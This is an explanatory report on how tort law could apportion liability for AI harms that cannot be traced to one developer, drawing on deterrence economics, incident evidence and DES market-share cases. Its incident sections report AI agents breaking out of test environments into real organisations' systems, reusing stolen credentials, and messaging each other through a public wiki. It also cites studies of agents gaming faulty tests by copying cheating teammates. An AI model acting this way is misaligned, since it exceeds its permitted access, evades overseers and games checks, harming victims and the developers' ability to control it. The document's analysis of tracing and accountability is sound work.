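# Apportioning liability for AI harms that cannot be traced to one developer

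## Why liability needs an identified cause, and how AI can defeat it

Tort law decides when a person who has suffered a loss can make someone else pay for it. The two may have no contract with each other, like a driver and the pedestrian he hits, or a chemical plant and the families living downstream. Both AI developers and deployers can face tort claims. Developers are the firms that train AI models or materially modify them, and deployers are the firms or people that put a model to use or offer it to others.

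Apportioning liability means deciding which of several parties pays, and how much. This is usually straightforward after a car crash because the cars remain as evidence, but it can be hard with AI. Criminals might use a model to write an attack on a power grid and leave nothing behind that points to one company's product. Or the evidence might lead to a model that one firm trained, another modified and a third released. Such harm is untraceable, meaning that AI caused it but nobody can show that it came from one identified developer. Size is a separate difficulty, because a company might owe more than it owns after a catastrophic harm (mass death or injury, or damage of about a billion dollars or more).

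### What a victim has to prove

A person suing for negligence in an American court must establish four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused her a real loss. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model jury instruction, combines these into three: the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff was harmed, and the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Judges decide whether a duty existed, and juries decide whether the defendant breached it, usually with no more specific standard than what a reasonably prudent person would have done.

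Causation has two parts, factual causation and proximate cause. Factual causation is tested by whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's wrong, known as the "but for" test. The US Supreme Court called this "textbook tort law" in a 2020 ruling on a discrimination claim against Comcast, which FindLaw (2024) reprints, and left the burden of proof on the plaintiff throughout the case. Jury instructions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explain the test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. An injury can have several but-for causes. If one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, each is a but-for cause of the collision. Proximate cause limits how far responsibility extends, usually to harms that were foreseeable.

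A court can apply the but-for test when several parties are at fault, but it needs a particular defendant so that it can ask what would have happened without that defendant's conduct.

Negligence is the default rule. The main alternative is strict liability, under which an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts mostly reserve it for dangerous work such as blasting. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, describes two conditions that American courts generally require: the activity must be highly dangerous even when the injurer takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, thinks the second condition is a mistake. It could matter a great deal for AI, because whether the activity counts as uncommon depends on whether a court describes it as training the most capable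 models, which few firms do, or using them, which hundreds of millions of people do.

Strict liability would spare the victim the hard task of showing that the developer failed to exercise reasonable care, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains. She would still have to show whose system hurt her. This causal requirement matters more under strict liability than under negligence, as Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) shows with an example about pollution. If a firm pollutes an area where cancer also has other causes, making it pay for every cancer there may make socially worthwhile production unprofitable. Under negligence, a looser causal rule does less damage because a careful firm still pays nothing and a careless one only has more reason to take care.

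### Compensation and deterrence

Tort law compensates injured people and discourages excessive risk, and many lawyers would add that it rights a wrong between two parties. When the wrongdoer is unknown, compensation is still possible, but it may not deter anyone. A public fund could pay the victims of an untraceable AI attack without anyone learning which model the attackers used, but if the money came from general taxes, the fund would give developers no reason to be more careful.

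Insurance also compensates people more cheaply than lawsuits do. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends, on average, a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. He concludes that if society had no need to create incentives for safety, it would do best to drop liability and let insurance compensate victims. Much of the case for suing AI developers therefore rests on the threat of a suit making them more careful before harm occurs.

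Economists have a compact way to write that effect. In a survey from 2005, Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, supposes that a firm spends an amount *x* on care, that an accident then has probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and that the accident does harm *h*. The total expected cost to society is

*x* + *p(x)h*

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. A strictly liable firm pays for its own care, and it pays *h* whenever the accident happens. Its expected bill is the same sum, so by looking after its own money it chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. This works only if the firm expects to pay probability times harm in full. Halve the second term and the firm will generally buy too little care.

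Negligence leads a firm to take the same level of care as strict liability does. The court sets the required care at the best level, and the firm meets it to avoid liability for the harm. But besides measuring the harm, as it would under strict liability, the court must also work out the best level of care and find out what the firm did. Judge Learned Hand put the calculation into algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. On his test, a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury times its size.

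This calculation leaves out precautions that a court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A developer's equivalent might be how hard its staff looked for dangerous behaviour before a release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know what safety problems came up in development and how their models did in internal tests, and that much of this information never reaches outsiders.

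A negligence rule also leads careful firms to release too many models. A careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that happen despite its care, so when it decides how many models to release, it counts the cost of precautions but ignores the remaining expected harm. Strict liability makes the firm pay for that harm too. The distinction between care level (how safely a firm does something) and activity level (how much of it the firm does) goes back to *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980). It may matter more for AI than for most products, because the remaining expected harm may be larger, which makes excess releases more harmful.

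### How AI breaks the link

All of this requires an identifiable defendant, and often there is one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes lawsuits over the deaths of two teenagers. The families who sued knew that one had confided in Character.AI and the other in ChatGPT.

The first difficulty is that several firms may train, modify or release the same model. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives a simple example in which one company supplies training data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it (trains it further for some purpose), a fourth deploys it, and a user then does harm with it. All five may be but-for causes, like the two drivers at the junction, and it is hard to prove how much each contributed. Product liability, the branch of tort law for defective goods, also fits badly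 because it presumes that the defect was there when the product left its maker, whereas a later firm may have removed the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be responsible for harmful modifications to open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter.

The firms in the chain may not know much either, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists several reasons. Companies keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. Some have created a risk without noticing. Other risks come only from the combination of parts that different firms supplied, so no single firm's decision produced them. These risks are the worst for a plaintiff in a negligence suit, because every firm may have taken reasonable care over its own part. *No One to Blame* (2026) examines an extreme case, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries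 out tasks with little supervision). The agent has five layers of suppliers and can rewrite its own instructions as it runs, so nobody could reconstruct the chain after an incident.

Foreseeability causes difficulty too. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce for a new input, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will choose. This objection to liability seems weaker than it sounds, because a court can ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and often it was. But general foreseeability gives a court no way to divide fault among several parties. Without a way to divide it, either victims go unpaid or developers face bills they cannot predict.

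Courts often rely on common sense to pick among causes, and those judgments may be odd when one of the causes is an AI system. Carro and Lagnado gave 50 people a story in which a user told an AI system to make money and the system, on its own initiative, hacked bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42. When the researchers added the developer to the story, participants judged the developer highly causal too. That lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. The participants were online volunteers reading a short vignette, without lawyers or a judge's instructions, so the numbers are a poor guide to verdicts. But if jurors think the same way, they will assign some of the responsibility to the AI system, which has no money to pay damages.

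Courts have dealt with unidentified defendants before. Spitz's *From Res Ipsa Loquitur to Diethylstilbestrol* distinguishes plaintiffs who identify the injurer during the suit, and so have no problem, from those who cannot narrow the list much and get nothing. The hard cases lie in between, where the plaintiff can name a group but not the member who harmed her. The classic example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage that could cause cancer in the patients' daughters decades later. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California noted that about 200 companies had made DES and that, with two exceptions, the companies had won the suits decided so far because the daughters could not name the manufacturer. The court adopted market-share liability, under which makers pay in proportion to their sales when nobody knows who made the harmful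 unit.

Even when victims can identify the responsible firm, they may not receive compensation. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. Because it cannot lose more than it has, it takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity.

### Three developers and a $100 billion harm

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the market for some kind of AI model. Each has a 0.4% chance per year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm from each is then $400 million a year, although A sells two and a half times as much as C.

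A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would cut one developer's chance of causing harm from 0.4% to 0.1%, and its expected harm from $400 million to $100 million. Since this prevents more expected harm than the safeguard costs, all three firms ought to buy it. The total annual cost to society, including safeguards and expected harm, would then fall from $1.2 billion to $900 million.

Whether a firm buys the safeguard depends on the share of its own harm it expects to pay for. If that share is *s*, the firm's yearly cost in millions of dollars is 400*s* without the safeguard and 200 + 100*s* with it.

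| Share of its harm the firm expects to pay | Yearly cost without safeguard | Yearly cost with safeguard | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400 million | $300 million | Yes |
| 80% | $320 million | $280 million | Yes |
| Two thirds | $267 million | $267 million | Break-even |
| 50% | $200 million | $250 million | No |
| 20% | $80 million | $220 million | No |

The firm buys the safeguard only if it bears at least two thirds of the $300 million in harm that the safeguard would prevent, because the safeguard costs $200 million. This assumes that the firm buys when it would break even. The table uses strict liability. A negligence rule gives the same threshold if victims can recover only for harms that the safeguard would have stopped. If a careless firm is instead liable for every harm it causes, including those the safeguard would not have stopped, the threshold falls to half, because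 buying the safeguard then removes all of its liability.

This analysis assumes that firms care about average cost and not about risk itself, that courts measure the harm correctly, and that victims can do nothing to protect themselves. It also assumes that accidents are rare and independent. The chance that at least one of the three firms causes a disaster in a given year is about 1.2%, and the chance that two do is roughly one in 21,000, small enough to ignore. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Bengio and colleagues note that even separately built models may share vulnerabilities, and one flaw in three products could produce three disasters in the same month.

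If investigators trace only 60% of such harms to the right developer, a firm expects to pay $240 million a year without the safeguard and $260 million with it, so it does not adopt the safeguard. Even perfect tracing would not change this if the firm had less than about $67 billion to lose. The textbook remedy, which Shavell sets out, is to raise damages so that an injurer who pays for a harm *h* only with probability *q* is charged *h/q* when it does pay. At 60%, that comes to about $167 billion for a $100 billion harm. The firm must then be able to pay $167 billion for the incentive to be right, so raising damages this way leaves more firms judgment-proof. The court must also know *q*, the proportion of AI harms that investigators trace.

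## Incident evidence on tracing AI harm

Nobody has a good estimate of *q*, the proportion of AI harms that investigators trace to the right developer. The best evidence comes from a run of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems, and from a few experiments on groups of agents.

Tracing can fail in four ways. The victim may not know which model caused the harm. The model may be known, but several firms may have helped develop it. Agents from different developers may together cause a harm that none would have caused alone. Or many small contributions may add up to a harm that is visible only in statistics. Most of the incidents involve unknown models, and there is less evidence on the other three problems.

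### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had got into its systems. It had traces of the intruder but had not identified it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains how the agent was identified. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its own network, and staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys in an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used for storage. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them, Hugging Face had already replaced two, because its investigators had seen the intruder take them. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

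Neither company could have matched the records alone. Three days before the match, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Within a day of the match, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had driven the attack during an internal test.

The announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models that were supposed to be attacking fictional companies had reached the internet and got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic was at first able to contact two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, they might never have known that they had been attacked or whose model had done it.

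SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, which the first search had missed, in a separate batch of transcripts it came across while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The first search had therefore caught three of the four cases then known, a miss rate of at least 25%, though four cases are too few for a reliable estimate. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). A month later, Anthropic was reporting incidents that involved government systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

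| Break-in | When | How the developer came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face matched records on 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Three organisations, by Claude models | April to July | Anthropic searched its test logs on 23–24 July | About three months for the earliest |
| A fourth organisation, by a Claude model | January | Anthropic found the missed logs in August | About seven months |
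| Australian agency holding Medicare data | June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | About three months |

The Australian case comes from *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). In all four rows, the developer's own records or admission identified it.

Both companies accepted that their models had done it, but this fell well short of accepting liability. Anthropic could plausibly have blamed its contractor, Irregular, because the tests ran in Irregular's environment, which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left open to the internet. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that promise covered only repairs. Neither company's July announcement offered the victims money. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports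 that American law has yet to settle whether developers or users are liable for such harm.

This can weaken deterrence, because a firm that pays only for the harm it finds in its own logs has a reason to search them less thoroughly or keep fewer of them. In the three-developer example, *q* is therefore partly the firm's own choice. The White House's AI task force seems to have recognized the problem. On 9 October it told companies to disclose incidents immediately and threatened unspecified consequences for delay.

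The same logs can help a plaintiff show carelessness. According to OpenAI's report, staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

### When nobody knows which model it was

For four days in July, Hugging Face was in this position. In September, Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors described a messier case, in which AI agents used a public German wiki as a message board. The agents were apparently taking a web research test and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages about it (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

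Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how outsiders then looked for more activity by searching for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. One group of volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. Nolan reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tied attacks on an Australian health agency and an American data site directly to the group of agents behind the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce had strong evidence of similar activity as far back as March and weaker evidence from November 2025, whereas OpenAI had disclosed nothing earlier than May.

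Unusual names and phrases can link one website to another quite well. Linking the websites to a company takes further evidence, such as a server name. The method has no established error rate because nobody outside the company has the correct answers to check its results against.

Accounts and access keys can lead investigators to the wrong person. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. An investigator who relied on account names would have started with 14 uninvolved people. Agent identifiers are meant to fix this. The firm running an agent would attach a tag to each of its requests so that a website could look up who was responsible. The tag would work for agents that stay on the routes their developer planned, but it would do little to trace a criminal who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, or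 agents that get around the developer's network controls, as OpenAI's did.

Watermarking is one of two technical methods for identifying a model from its output. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in that output. In one common design, the developer uses a secret key to divide the possible next words in half, differently at each step, and nudges the model towards the favoured half. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured words, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text. If 140 out of 200 words are favoured, the chance of ordinary text containing at least that many is less than one in 100 million. For 14 out of 20, the same proportion, the chance is about 6%, so the evidence is far too weak to accuse anyone.

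Watermarks work better in long passages of prose than in short messages or computer commands, where the model has little freedom to choose its words. Paraphrasing can also remove the watermark. And the developer has to add it, which rules out most of the models a careful criminal would choose.

Model fingerprinting needs no such cooperation. An investigator compares a suspect model's answers, or text it left behind, with samples from known models and picks the closest match. The main danger is that the model responsible is not among the known models, because a test that always picks the closest match will still return a name. If the test correctly identifies 95% of outputs from listed models, but 30% of attacks come from unlisted ones, only about two thirds of the names it returns will be right.

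That would still satisfy a civil court, which asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. The effect on deterrence is less obvious. A listed firm expects to pay for 95% of the harm its own model does, well above the two thirds at which the firms in the earlier example buy the safeguard. But a third of the judgments fall on the wrong firm, which could not have prevented them by buying any safeguard. Unlike missed attributions, which weaken a firm's reason to take care, these false ones act more like a tax on being listed.

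### One model, several developers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model it had made by distillation, training Meta's Llama on text generated by its own R1 model. Anyone could download the model and train it further. If a modified copy later helped someone commit a crime, Meta, DeepSeek and at least one other party would have contributed to the model. No provider would have a log of the copy's use, because it would be running on a private machine.

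It is easier to trace a model's ancestry than to divide the blame for a harm. A fine-tuned model's parameters usually stay close to its parent's, so an investigator with both sets could probably recognise Llama. R1 contributed through generated text, so its influence would show only in the model's behaviour. The investigator could not tell from either comparison who removed a safeguard unless someone had kept the versions in between. DeepSeek's release illustrates a chain of development rather than a harm, and real injuries in which such a chain matters remain hard to document.

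The break-ins show what happens when a known model harms someone through other parties' equipment. Anthropic and Irregular together left the test environment open, and Anthropic says neither was aware of it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents passed through a testing application that somebody else had put on the internet without a password. Hugging Face corrected its first account of the third parties involved. OpenAI had admitted its part and opened its logs to outside reviewers, but Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that whoever deployed the application remained unknown.

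Investigators can sometimes use good logs to estimate each model's share of the activity in an incident. Two OpenAI models took part in the attack, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the records, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The rest came mainly from an unreleased model. Since both models belonged to OpenAI, the split did not affect how liability would be divided between developers.

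If the models had belonged to rival firms, each firm would have disputed the figure, with some reason. A model's share of the activity is a poor measure of how much it contributed to the harm, because a model that did 5% of the work might have found the one password that mattered. The reviewers also depended on what OpenAI gave them. METR (2026), which took part in the same review, notes that OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and that OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope. A court could order fuller disclosure, but only from companies it had already identified.

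### Agents from different developers

Hackers have used agents from two developers in one campaign. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, investigators received a compromised computer and found complete installations of Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, along with their session logs and prompts. The developers were easy to identify because the machine had survived. The same criminals used both agents as tools, so the case is more like one offender using two tools than a harm that arose from the interaction of separate systems.

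Harm is harder to trace when each agent would have behaved acceptably alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such a case using programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated.

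Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether that code had passed. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round after it started to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

In large teams that saw no earlier work, almost no agents cheated, so under the but-for test the planted agent looks like a cause of most of the cheating that followed. But every agent that copied it also broke its own instructions and is a but-for cause of its own cheating. If the planted agent and the copying agents had come from different firms, a court would have two kinds of defendant and no obvious way to divide liability between them.

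It would at least have a reason to include the firms whose agents copied. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these tests and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so developers seem able to build models that resist cheating. The ranking of models may not be stable, though. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an older Claude model copying far more often than GPT-5.5.

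In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals included catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost per patient under $1,000, but the researchers designed the task so that no program could do both. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

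Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own part of the program, checked the whole less often, and tended to ignore or explain away problems outside their part. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving everyone a written safety specification reliably helped, but having agents review each other's work did not.

This closely resembles the chain of firms that each take reasonable care over their own component. It also suggests that the defendant should be whoever set up the team, usually the deployer. Nobody could identify the one agent that caused a missed case of sepsis, but whoever set up the team could have appointed a safety lead.

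Neither study combined models from different developers. Every agent in Vaid's networks ran one OpenAI model, and every team in the sepsis study ran one Anthropic model. Both studies show that harm can arise between systems, though the harms were mild or simulated. How often it arises between different companies' systems is still a guess.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue from legal doctrine that several agents working together can hide the human decisions behind a harm. In their example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent launches others that copy protected material on a large scale. They propose that courts draw a causal map of the developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users and assess each agent's goals, foresight and safety design. Such a map would help a judge who has the facts, but getting them would mean joining logs from every provider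 involved. OpenAI and Hugging Face joined theirs, but in these cases the companies might expect to be sued.

### Harm that shows only in totals

Agents requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which came to light through the university's public statistics page (Fortune, 2026). One request does no harm, and even the total seems to have done little. But the requests left the agents' queries and somebody's access key in a public log, which let an outside researcher connect the requests with the wider activity.

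Fraud is a more serious case, and there is usually no such log. Bengio and colleagues find ample documentation that criminals use AI for scams and blackmail, but only limited data on how common or severe the harm is. Suppose reported frauds rise from 100,000 to 130,000 a year after criminals adopt AI, and AI accounts for the entire increase. The chance that any one victim would have escaped without AI is 30,000 in 130,000, or 23%. None of the 130,000 could show that AI more likely than not caused her loss, even though it caused 30,000 of the losses. If AI were still the only cause of the increase, frauds would have to more than double before an average victim could meet that standard, and she would still need to identify a developer.

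Provider logs are little help to a scam victim. A developer might spot accounts that write suspicious messages, but would rarely learn which messages had cost someone money. Watermarks or fingerprints could be more useful on a large sample. They might show that 40% of scam messages came from one company's model without showing who wrote to whom, and an investigator could correct that percentage for the test's known errors. This would give a court a basis for dividing damages by each company's share, although watermarks are weakest on short texts such as scam messages.

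### What incident databases leave out

Counting entries in a public database of AI incidents could misstate how often tracing fails, because the same incident can appear more than once. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a database that draws largely on news coverage. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) covers the three July disclosures, with an AI-generated summary. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), added a month later, covers the same break-ins. A simple count would include them twice, each time with a developer named.

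Missing cases are a worse problem than double counting, which a careful reader can correct. These cases are missing because nobody traced the harm to AI, which is also what makes them relevant here. A break-in produces no article if the victim never notices it or blames it on an ordinary hacker. The Anthropic cases entered the database because Anthropic searched its logs and published what it found. Otherwise, there would have been three fewer victims on record, and nobody counting the entries could have known that any were missing.

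A method used to count wild animals can estimate how many cases nobody has found. If two people search independently, the overlap between their lists indicates how much both have missed. Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman write that Von Arx's group had credible evidence of agents on 23 previously unreported sites. Suppose another search had found 14, with 7 on both lists. The estimated total would be 23 × 14 / 7, or 46. The two lists together would contain 30 sites, leaving about 16 undiscovered.

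But the searches were not independent. At least one volunteer began with the original researchers' data, so the searchers would tend to find the same sites, which would make the estimate too low. The method also counts only the kinds of harm that somebody is looking for. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

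## Court decisions on injuries whose maker is unknown

American, Dutch and British judges have all relaxed the causation rule for victims who cannot say which of several parties injured them, usually where every defendant had been careless in the same way and created the same kind of danger. They agree much less about who should pay the share of damages owed by a firm that has disappeared or gone bankrupt.

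### From two hunters to two hundred drug companies

In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters with identical shotguns fired carelessly toward a third man, who was hit in the eye but could not show whose gun the shot came from. The chance that each hunter had hit him was 50%, so under the usual rule he would have lost to both. California's highest court instead required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole loss. Lawyers call this alternative liability.

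One justification is that defendants usually know more than the victim. *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (New York Court of Appeals, 1989) explains that two defendants who could win by staying silent would do so, whereas the threat of paying for everything makes them talk. But the Supreme Court of California had pointed out in 1980 that neither hunter knew more than the victim. It preferred the simpler reason that careless people should bear the loss rather than the innocent person they may have hurt.

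Alternative liability therefore applies only if every defendant was careless. In one California case, a defective sabre injured a man, and somebody then mixed it up with other sabres, so he could not tell which of two manufacturers had made it. The court refused to shift the burden of proof because only one of them had sold a defective sabre, and both companies won.

Judith Sindell faced a different problem in her DES case, which the California court decided in 1980. The defendants had all sold the same drug, but only five of its roughly 200 makers remained in her appeal, and quite possibly none of the five had made the pills her mother took. The court therefore thought it unfair to require each of them to prove that it had not made the pills. It also rejected two other theories of liability.

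Under the doctrine of concerted action, people who agree on a careless plan are all liable for the result. The DES companies had relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing, but the judges saw this as ordinary business practice. If it counted as an agreement, nearly every manufacturer would be liable for its competitors' products.

Industry-wide liability came from a 1972 federal case about blasting caps, which had injured 13 children in 12 accidents. The six defendants made up almost the whole American industry, followed the same inadequate safety standard and delegated some safety work to a trade association. The federal judge thought they might jointly control the risk, but warned against extending the idea to an industry with many small producers. The California court declined to apply it to DES because there were too many makers, they had no comparable trade association,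 and a federal regulator had largely set the standards. The blasting-cap reasoning would fit a handful of AI laboratories with shared safety standards better than it fit the drug companies.

The court then adopted market-share liability, drawing largely on an article that Naomi Sheiner had written as a law student. Suppose a company sold a fifth of all the DES prescribed in pregnancy, and 100 daughters each lost $1 million. The company probably injured about 20 of them, so it ought to pay $20 million. If nobody can tell which 20, it pays a fifth of each of the 100 claims, which also totals $20 million.

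The rule had two limits. The plaintiff had to sue the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Sheiner had suggested 75 to 80%, but the court gave no figure, and in 1985 it held that one company with 10% of national sales was not enough. A defendant could avoid liability by proving that it could not have made the pills the mother took. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it did not make DES until after her birth.

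Three of the seven judges dissented. Justice Richardson objected that a company might have to pay a woman it had almost certainly not injured. The majority answered that the errors would roughly cancel over many cases, but this depends on most victims suing and on courts in other states applying a similar rule. Richardson also objected that a woman who knows which company hurt her gets nothing if that company is bankrupt, while a woman who does not know can collect from a whole industry. This objection is fair, although how much the second woman can collect depends on a point the court left open.

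### Three ways to divide the damages

It was still unsettled whether each company owed only its own share. Under several liability it does, and the victim bears any share she cannot collect. Under joint and several liability, she may collect her whole loss from any one of the liable companies. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California unanimously chose several liability, settling the question for at least 69 pending cases, in which a typical complaint named 170 or more companies. The court reasoned that joint liability would divide damages by the companies' ability to pay, whereas market shares were meant to divide them by the likelihood that each company had caused the harm. For the same reason, it refused to increase the solvent companies' shares so that the victim could recover her whole loss.

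New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, followed a year later, when nearly 500 similar suits were pending in the state. It adopted national shares from the start because California's lawyers had spent years trying to work out shares for smaller areas before settling on the national market. The court admitted that a company's payments in New York would not match the harm it had done there. A company that had sold only on the West Coast would still owe its national percentage to every New York victim. The court justified this by pointing to the danger each company had created for the public at large.

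On that reasoning, a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy has to pay even if it can show that the plaintiff's mother took another brand. The majority thought it would be a windfall for a company to escape liability just because its pill had a memorable shape. Judge Mollen, who dissented on this point, noted that no other state with collective liability for DES had refused to hear such proof. He would have dismissed the companies that could prove they had not made the pill and held the rest jointly liable for the full loss.

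Wisconsin's Supreme Court had taken a third approach in Collins v. Eli Lilly (1984), because it doubted that anyone could reconstruct market shares from the surviving records. A plaintiff there needs to sue only one company and may recover all her damages from it. If she sues several, the jury divides the damages according to blame. It may consider each company's market share, along with whether the company tested the drug, issued warnings, led or followed its rivals into the market, and kept selling after it should have known of the danger.

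This gives more credit for precautions than the California or New York rule, because a company that had tested and warned would pay less than a careless rival of the same size. The New York judges acknowledged this advantage, but they did not want juries to weigh the conduct of scores of companies again in each of hundreds of cases.

Many courts refused all of these rules. In *Beyond Market Share Liability*, Rostron counted six states whose highest courts had adopted some form of market-share liability by 2004, and five whose highest courts had rejected it for any product. According to Page (2019), judges who refused often said that the legislature should make such a change. Page's paper, *Write This Down*, offers state legislatures a model statute.

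### One claim under four rules

Suppose a DES daughter has lost $1 million. Company A sold 40% of the DES prescribed in pregnancy nationally, B sold 25%, C sold 15% and D sold 10%. D is bankrupt, and the many small firms that sold the remaining 10% no longer exist. The daughter sues A, B and C, and C proves that her mother did not take its pill.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | She collects |
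|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: own share only, innocent firms leave | $400,000 | $250,000 | Nothing | $650,000 |
| New York: own share only, nobody leaves | $400,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 | $800,000 |
| Washington: B has lost its sales records | $400,000 | $600,000 | Nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Judge Mollen's proposal: joint liability, innocent firms leave | Up to $1,000,000 | Up to $1,000,000 | Nothing | $1,000,000 |

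In California and New York, the plaintiff does not recover the $200,000 that D and the small firms would have owed. In California she also loses C's $150,000, though that result is debatable. If her mother could not have taken C's pills, A made 40 of every 85 pills her mother might have taken, or 47%. Sindell's wording arguably supports 47%, but the table uses 40%, following the later refusal to inflate shares.

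Washington's highest court adopted its rule in 1984. The rule presumes that the remaining defendants have equal shares adding up to 100%, and lets each prove that its real share was smaller. A proves its 40% share. B cannot prove its 25% share, so it has to pay the other 60%. This gives companies a stronger reason to keep good records than any other DES rule does. The victim recovers in full only because B's records are missing. If B could prove its share, she would collect $650,000, as in California.

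Under several liability, D's bankruptcy reduces what the victim recovers but not what A pays. Over many cases, A's total payments still roughly match the harm it did. Joint liability protects the victim from D's bankruptcy, but what A pays then no longer depends only on its own conduct.

### When products are not equally dangerous

American courts have seldom applied market-share liability to products other than the drug DES. Rostron found only a handful of reported cases that did, involving mineral spirits, a petrol additive, a vaccine, blood-clotting proteins and asbestos brake pads. Judges usually refuse because the product is not "fungible", or interchangeable.

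Interchangeability can mean that buyers can swap one brand for another, that nobody can tell the brands apart, or that each unit carries the same danger. Pharmacists swapped one brand of DES for another, but the pills came in different sizes, shapes and colours, and some had lettering on them. Sales were a fair way to divide the damages because a milligram of any brand carried the same risk. Rostron argues that only this equal danger matters for dividing the damages, and that the other kinds of interchangeability only help to explain why a victim cannot name the maker.

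Courts have mostly declined to apply market-share liability to asbestos products, which contained varying amounts of the mineral and so were not equally dangerous. In 1982 one federal court held that it could not even adjust companies' market shares to reflect the difference. A California appeal court made an exception for brake pads, whose makers used the same kind of asbestos in broadly similar amounts.

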